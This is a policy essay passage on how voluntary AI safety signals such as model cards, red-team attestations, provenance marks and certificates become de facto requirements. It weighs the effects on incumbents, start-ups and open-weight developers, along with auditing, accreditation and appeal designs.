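*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on a private electrical code that many local governments adopted. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that published it, paid their expenses and told them how to vote. The proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had broken none of the association's rules, but the Supreme Court held that this did not protect them from an antitrust suit.

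The boiler committee and the steel makers each exploited a safety code that officials had adopted or were likely to adopt. A rigged vote gains a company little until buyers or governments rely on the standard, so hardening increases the reward for capturing it. But no comparable case has arisen over an AI safety standard, and a small firm's failure on a demanding test doesn't by itself show that the test is rigged. The objection in *Radiant Burners* was also to a joint refusal to deal, not to testing itself.

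Mueller and Yoo answer the charge of capture by arguing that chip makers, cloud companies, model developers and firms that build products on other firms' models want different things and can block one another. They add that large firms also dominate lobbying and public rulemaking, so giving the task to a government would not remove the problem. Both points are fair, but chip makers and cloud companies have no particular reason to defend a small model developer, and they may be content with a standard that only their largest customers can meet.

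### Reaching officials and assessors first

An entrant that can afford a test may still be unable to get one. A FedRAMP applicant generally needed a federal agency to sponsor it. Four of the providers that GAO consulted, two of them small businesses, had trouble finding a sponsor. Agencies told these providers that they wanted the service but did not want to pay for the staff to review it. A provider that already sells to an agency can ask that agency to sponsor it.

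Assessors can also be scarce. In its comments on CMMC, the Small Business Administration's advocacy office relayed contractors' fears that small firms would be last to get certificates if there were too few assessors. Suppose assessors can certify 1,000 firms a year and 3,000 need a certificate before they can bid. The last firms in line would miss about two years of contracts, however much they were willing to pay.

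In AI, the clearest example of hardening that favors incumbents is the White House's unpublished testing framework, which the large companies had read by September 2026 but most open-source developers had not. A company that knows the testing threshold can plan a launch around it. But OpenAI's launch was still delayed and Anthropic still faced export controls despite their closeness to the government, while a smaller developer without such ties avoided both.

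The evidence about insurers is weaker. In most kinds of insurance, an established firm has years of claims records that a new one lacks. Almost nobody has such records for AI agents yet, so an incumbent's advantage is smaller than usual. Lovable and ElevenLabs, both young companies, obtained certificates linked to insurance. Start-ups may lose this opportunity as insurers collect data on the systems they already cover.

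### Models that anyone can download

Some conditions assume that the developer runs the model on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse, install a filter or withdraw a faulty version. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up this control. It cannot suspend other people's copies or stop them from deleting safeguards. Flow-down clauses also may not apply to such a developer.

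Whether hardening hurts open-weight developers depends on what the gatekeeper requires. They can publish a model card as easily as anyone, and Gupta points out that the EU AI Act encourages developers of free and open-source tools to do so. Outside testers can examine open weights without the developer's permission, which should make independent red-teaming cheaper, but the results apply to the version tested and not to every modified copy. Requirements for continuous monitoring or for a mark that users cannot remove are much harder for open-weight developers to meet.

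Officials have made some allowances, such as exemptions for models with published weights in the federal purchasing memorandum and, reportedly, in the White House's testing plan. These exemptions depend on how a model is distributed rather than on the size of the firm, so they can also benefit incumbents such as Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models.

### How a badge can help a newcomer

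On one view, safety signals weaken incumbents because a good new firm can pass a test at once, while a reputation takes years to build. A hospital that has never heard of a start-up may buy from a famous company because the name is reassuring. If a trusted assessor certifies the start-up's product, the hospital has a reason to consider it.

Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, measured how much eBay's "Top Rated Seller" badge helped sellers on its British site. They found 1.6 million cases in which a seller had listed the same item at the same price both with and without the badge. The badge raised the chance of a sale by 7% on average. The increase was 45% larger for sellers with short records (the 25th percentile of eBay's feedback score) than for those with long ones (the 75th percentile).

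The badge was also worth about 50% more in product categories where few sellers had it than in those where many did, and almost twice as much in markets with many competing sellers as in markets that a few sellers dominated. Both results give AI start-ups less reason to expect a similar benefit. A certificate helps an unknown firm most when few others have it, so the advantage shrinks as the certificate becomes a requirement. A few firms also dominate the market for the most capable AI models.

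Making a badge harder to get can also attract newcomers. In September 2009, eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with the stricter "Top Rated Seller". *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) compares 400 subcategories of goods, which the new rules affected to different degrees. Where the share of badged sellers fell by 10% more, 3% more new sellers entered over the next few months.

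Their explanation is that buyers learn more from a strict badge about the sellers who have it and less about those who don't. Suppose three sellers have true qualities of 90, 60 and 20, and buyers pay each according to its expected quality.

| Seller's quality | Price when 90 and 60 have the badge | Price when only 90 has it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 75 | 90 |
| 60 | 75 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 |

Buyers stop confusing the middling seller with the best one and start confusing it with the worst, so both the best and the worst gain. Entry on eBay followed this pattern, with a larger share of new sellers coming from the top and bottom fifths of the quality range. Sellers who lost the badge got lower relative prices, but some improved their service and won it back within three months.

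The rise in the number of new sellers was no longer statistically significant after seven to twelve months, but the rise in their average quality lasted. The published version, *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2023), concentrates on quality and on how established sellers responded.

The eBay badge never became a requirement, and this matters more than the numbers. A seller without it could still sell, at a price of 40 in the example. If buyers refused to deal with unbadged sellers, the sellers at 60 and 20 would earn nothing, and only a newcomer sure of qualifying would enter. To qualify, a seller needed at least 100 transactions and $3,000 of sales over the previous year. A newcomer could build that record on eBay without a badge, but an AI start-up would be shut out if it needed a certificate to win its first customer and needed customers to qualify for the certificate.

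### Rules written for the largest firms

Legislators often exempt small firms, and in 2026 the heaviest US conditions fell on the leading developers. Illinois and New York reserved their strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1.5 million audit would take at most 0.3% of such a company's revenue, so the size comparison matters much less. The export controls affected Anthropic, the delayed launch affected OpenAI, and the six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors are among the largest in the industry. If these conditions shift the competitive balance at all, they probably help smaller rivals.

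Some rules don't exempt small firms. California removed its exemption for smaller image generators, and the Pentagon never granted one for CMMC. Tomei and colleagues argue that disclosure duties should vary with a company's size.

But a legal exemption doesn't bind private buyers. A bank may send the same questionnaire to OpenAI and to a start-up with $2 million in sales, because it needs to know the product's risks in either case. Once the largest developers have audit reports, the bank may expect one from everybody. A law that exempts small firms can therefore create a de facto requirement for them by making audit reports common among their competitors. The exemption would still matter to a start-up that sells mainly to consumers, who don't send questionnaires.

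### The power of certifiers and gatekeepers

When a signal hardens, certifiers may gain more than incumbents. The vendor described earlier would lose $1.2 million a year in margin without a certificate. If only one body can issue it, and the assessment costs that body $100,000, it could charge almost $1.2 million and the vendor would still be better off paying. A second certifier would push the price down, but vendors would then have a reason to choose the one whose assessment was easier to pass.

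Certifiers also decide what a requirement means in practice. Two cloud providers told GAO that FedRAMP assessors interpreted the program's rules inconsistently, and one said that an assessor's interpretation could greatly increase its costs. The Pentagon let the market set the price of CMMC assessments. A small firm with one contract at stake has less room than a large firm to shop around or dispute an assessor's interpretation.

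AI certifiers have even more freedom because some write their own criteria. Gupta describes organizations that offer certification marks based on their own schemes, and an association of algorithmic auditors that hopes to lay the foundation for auditing standards. Gupta suggests that government accreditation could make such firms more credible. It would also give the government a say in who may certify.

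Some gatekeepers are also AI incumbents. Google develops models, runs YouTube and an app store, belongs to C2PA and shares its SynthID watermark with other developers. Its decisions about which marks YouTube detects could affect companies that compete with its image generators. C2PA's trust list gives the coalition similar influence over toolmakers. None of this shows that Google or C2PA has treated a rival unfairly, but a start-up has good reason to prefer a gatekeeper that doesn't compete with it.

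Government officials who can delay a launch also have power over incumbents, as Anthropic and OpenAI found. A leading developer may therefore keep its lead over smaller firms but lose much of its independence.

### Which signals favor incumbents

| Signal | Burden on a small firm | Who sets the terms | Can an open-weight developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Light, unless the buyer demands new tests | The developer, or the buyer's contract | Yes |
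| Red-team attestation | Heavy if an outsider tests each major version | The buyer or the tester | Yes, for the version tested |
| Provenance mark | The C2PA specification is free, but vetting takes staff time | C2PA, regulators and platforms | Partly, because users can delete the marking code |
| Certificate | Heavy, and similar in dollars for large and small firms | A standards body or the certifier | Yes for company procedures, less easily for a running product |

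The argument that hardening strengthens incumbents is strongest for certificates. The CMMC estimates show that certification may cost small firms almost as much as large ones, and the boiler case shows that an incumbent can use a seat on the standards committee to its own advantage. Yet a certificate is also the signal most likely to help an unknown firm, at least until all its competitors have one. For provenance marks, control over the list of accepted products matters more than the cost of making a mark.

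Model cards give incumbents the least protection. A start-up can write one in a few days, and buyers have little reason to prefer a famous company's card to a more detailed one from an unknown company. But because a card takes so little work, careless firms can produce one too, and a buyer who wants stronger evidence will usually be asking for something small firms find harder to afford.

Red-team attestations fall in between, because their cost to the vendor depends on who pays for the test. If forty hospitals share the cost of testing a start-up's tool, the start-up may pay nothing. If each hospital requires its own test at the vendor's expense, an incumbent can spread the cost over thousands of customers, which a start-up cannot do.

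## Designing signals that may become requirements

Forty hospitals can share one red-team test only if someone designs it to be shared before each hospital writes its own terms. Such design choices are easiest to make while the signal is still voluntary. But writers on AI governance disagree about whether voluntary signals should become requirements at all.

### Three views on hardening

Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that voluntary practice has to come first because AI changes faster than regulators can. Marchant defines soft law as instruments that set expectations a government cannot directly enforce, such as private standards, codes of conduct and certification programs. Those who write them can revise them without formal rulemaking, try several at once and apply them across borders. Business partners, insurers and courts can enforce them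 indirectly. Lessons from their use can then inform legislation, and soft law gradually "hardens".

Marchant calls this a second-best solution. Only careful firms comply, vague wording makes compliance hard to measure, and some companies use codes to cover up poor conduct. The approach also depends on standards staying easy to revise, which is doubtful once buyers have copied them into thousands of contracts.

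Conner wants Congress to legislate openly, so that developers get public rules, reasons and a way to appeal. The Center for American Progress article recommends disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override whenever a president restricts a model under any legal power. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permitting already combine published criteria, public comment and records that courts can eventually review.

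Congress may take years to provide any of this. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, cites the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 and again in December 2025 without getting a floor vote.

The third group wants signals to stay voluntary and agencies to attach no consequences to them. The R Street Institute argued in 2023 comments to NTIA that no agency may mandate AI audits without clear authorization from Congress. RealClearMarkets' *A Safety-Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026) accepts "truly voluntary collaboration" on cybersecurity but opposes turning Executive Order 14409 into de facto regulation. Kristian Stout's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) supports the order's voluntary review but warns that it could favor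 incumbents and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

Conner and the third group both object to officials creating requirements that Congress never approved. But Conner wants Congress to hurry, while RealClearMarkets regards Congress's slowness as part of proper deliberation.

### One red-team report, three policies

Suppose most large developers commission an outside red-team report for each major model, and federal agencies come to believe that vendors with a report have fewer accidents. None of these writers discusses exactly this case, but their positions suggest different conclusions about it.

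Marchant would let agencies, banks and insurers start asking for the report while testers improved their methods. A legislature could later require the version that worked best. Until then, a vendor that thought the test was bad would have to persuade its customers one at a time.

Under Conner's approach, Congress would decide which models needed a report and what officials could do about a bad result. An official who held back a model because of its report would have to disclose the decision and defend it in court. If Congress did nothing, the report would have no legal force, however useful it was.

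The third group would let NIST publish advice on red-teaming and let vendors advertise their red-teaming reports, but would bar agencies from marking down a bidder without one. Agencies would then have to ignore information they had good reason to want. A bank could still insist on a report, so the policy would limit officials' ability to turn the signal into a requirement but would not stop private buyers from doing so.

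### Public criteria and secret questions

Designers can reduce some of these problems whichever view they hold. Tillipman proposes that the government publish its testing method and explain what a designation means, but keep the prompts, attack methods and detailed scoring secret. CAISI would maintain the public standard, and the NSA would describe the classified threats in a confidential annex. Tillipman concedes that CAISI would first need more money and a legal mandate from Congress.

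NIST's evaluation program already keeps its questions secret, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The questions are harder to keep secret if the model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can record them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to keep test questions or train on them. Auditors can also plant "canary" data, distinctive material that lets them check later whether a model has trained on the test.

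Developers also need to know whether a test applies to them. US export rules for computer hardware use public measures such as processor speed. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or capability, while keeping the red-team benchmarks classified. But developers may stay just below a public threshold, and one based on computing power can miss leading models, as the Illinois threshold may. A capability threshold would track danger more closely, but a precise one could show attackers which abilities worry officials most.

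### Separating the standard-setter from the judge

Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a "covered" model and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP.

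The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that contractors run these centers, which depend on federal support and must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors them. The Federation sees this as an advantage because the centers' agreements restrict outside work, which leaves the centers with no stake in any developer's success. But the same agreements make the centers less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which has contracts with all the centers the Federation names, so a center might hesitate to contradict the NSA.

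Adding an assessor also takes time. The Federation considers this manageable because the centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. But if an assessor and the NSA argued for a week, they would use up almost a quarter of the government's 30 days with the model.

Tillipman would spread the testing among accredited outside assessors so that no single institution had early access to every frontier model. But someone could then steal a model from more sites. If each site had a 1% yearly chance of a leak, the chance of a leak from at least one of ten independent sites would be nearly 10% a year.

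The Federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish the "function-based" criteria for trusted partners that the order lacks. These criteria would presumably depend on what an organization does, so a company that runs a power grid might qualify but a political party's national committee would not. Officials could still favor their friends when deciding which functions count, but that decision would be public.

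### Accredited assessors

Suppliers do not always keep their promises to follow good practice. President Biden observed in an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) that some federal software suppliers had committed to cybersecurity practices but left well-known, exploitable flaws unfixed. Outside assessors can check such promises, but the assessors need oversight too.

Singapore has chosen to accredit AI testing firms. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* describes a program from the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a government agency, that would build a list of accredited firms for companies to hire. Brundage and colleagues propose tiers of accreditation, with endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting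 Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

Developers that choose from a list of accredited auditors can still pick the most lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) therefore proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign each of those developers an auditor, so that auditors could no longer win business by being lenient.

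Careless developers could stay out of an opt-in scheme unless buyers or insurers required participation. The proposal also rests on the concern that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, which could also affect a federal clearinghouse.

Strict independence rules would make qualified auditors scarcer, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

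### Equivalent proof and comparable results

If a gatekeeper accepts only one test, whoever controls that test can shut firms out. A rule can avoid this by accepting other proof of the same result. Fryc notes that Colorado's original AI Act did this for risk programs. The alternative must also be affordable, and the expert route in *Fra.bo* was too expensive.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, give a broader reason for not prescribing a single method. Regulators struggle to translate legal goals into technical requirements, but if industry writes the requirements, private companies make value judgments that belong to the public. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes one way to divide the work, in which the government sets the safety outcomes and licenses competing organizations to verify that products achieve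 them. In May 2026, Connecticut authorized a voluntary pilot in which participating companies earn a "trusted market signal", according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom, which promotes this model, expects competition to produce better evaluations, but competition could also produce easier ones if developers choose their own verifiers.

Letting vendors meet a requirement with different but equivalent proof makes their products harder to compare. Suppose one vendor reports that 2% of 500 attacks by human experts succeeded, and another reports that 1% of 5,000 automated attacks did. Both may have shown that they meet the required outcome, but a hospital cannot tell which product is safer, because the experts may have tried harder attacks. Brundage and colleagues describe the same tension in auditing, where rigid standards encourage box-ticking and flexible ones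 let companies shop for a favorable opinion. One compromise would be to give every vendor the same short test and let them choose their proof for everything else. Vendors would then concentrate on the shared test, so its questions would have to stay secret and change often.

The conflict becomes more serious when a certificate brings legal protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes shielding certified developers from liability when customers misuse their models. Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action* describes a broader shield, in which certification by a licensed private body protects a developer from all tort liability in a state. *Private Standards as Liability Shields* proposes that states shield AI systems that conform to recognized risk-management standards. A larger shield gives developers more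 to gain from finding the easiest way to qualify. Brundage and colleagues warn that offering a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

### Lighter duties for small firms

Illinois and New York use a revenue threshold to exempt smaller developers from their strictest duties. A threshold is simple to apply, but it can discourage growth if the duty is expensive for a firm just above it. Suppose a $200,000 assessment applies to firms with more than $5 million in sales. A firm that grew from $4.9 million to $5.1 million in sales would go from paying nothing to paying about 4% of its sales. A fee that rose gradually with revenue would avoid this jump.

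The main objection to exempting small firms is the Pentagon's argument about CMMC, that a small firm's failure can do as much damage as a large one's. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023) suggests helping small firms comply, starting with a pilot AI Compliance Assistance Office in the Commerce Department. This help keeps the safety requirement intact and is still useful when a private buyer demands compliance from a firm the law exempts. It would probably reduce the cost of paperwork more than the cost of repairs or outside testing, which can be higher.

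### Expiry dates

An expiry date can apply to the requirement or to the evidence. The White House's purchasing memorandum, M-26-04, lapses after two years unless officials decide it is still worth having and renew it. Contract clauses based on the memorandum, such as the Energy Department's, would each need their own expiry date.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding list the assumptions behind it and expire automatically when an important one stops being true. For instance, a finding that a filter blocks weapons advice would expire if the developer replaced the filter. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, and re-examine a product after a new release or a serious incident.

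Signals that expire often are expensive for small firms. A developer that updates its model every six weeks and pays $30,000 per test would spend about $260,000 a year if every update required a new test. If only updates that affected the findings required one, and there were two of those a year, it would spend $60,000. Someone has to decide which updates affect the findings, and a developer that decides for itself will be tempted to call most updates minor.

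### A right to contest a refusal

A firm may fail a test because its product is dangerous or because the tester made a mistake. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct factual errors in a draft audit, supply missing evidence and respond to the conclusions before they become final. The auditor would record serious objections, and an arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes.

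A developer cannot contest a finding without knowing the reasons for it, but detailed reasons can reveal a secret test. If the test is classified, a reviewer with a security clearance could examine it for the developer, although the developer would then have to trust an argument it never saw.

Appeals also cause delay, which matters when a model might help attackers. Officials could keep a restriction in force during an appeal if the reviewer had to decide within a few days. That would protect the public better than suspending the restriction, but a developer that won its appeal would still lose a few days of sales.

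Auditing firms usually have far less money than AI developers, and Brundage and colleagues fear that the threat of a lawsuit could make auditors refuse the riskiest systems, which most need an audit. They suggest a narrow safe harbor for auditors who follow good practice. A company could still challenge an honest finding, but it couldn't bankrupt the auditor for making it.

### Putting audits into purchasing on purpose

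Most of the purchasing requirements described earlier spread without anyone planning their effect on the wider market. Brundage and colleagues want governments to influence the market deliberately by requiring audits when they buy AI, with the strictest terms in fields such as health and defense. A contract could specify the risks to cover, the level of assurance and the auditor's accreditation. Under their proposal, governments would also require frontier developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to read the audits.

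The third group would reject this plan because it attaches the consequences they want agencies to avoid. Brundage and colleagues see purchasing as a middle course between an industry-wide mandate and doing nothing. An agency that buys a diagnostic tool for its own hospitals has a stronger case for setting conditions than one that wants to control what everyone else may use.

An audit requirement could fail if agencies impose it before there are enough auditors. If accredited auditors can do 20 thorough audits a year and agencies suddenly require 100, the agencies would have to delay purchases, drop the condition or accept hurried work. Brundage and colleagues want regular public reports on how many audits the profession can handle and how good they are, so that buyers can raise demand gradually. An agency could begin by giving audited vendors extra points when it scores bids, and make the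 audit compulsory only when enough auditors are available.

Purchasing requirements would still not reach some developers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company that does not prioritize releasing products. If a developer has nothing to sell to an agency, only a law could require it to accept an audit.
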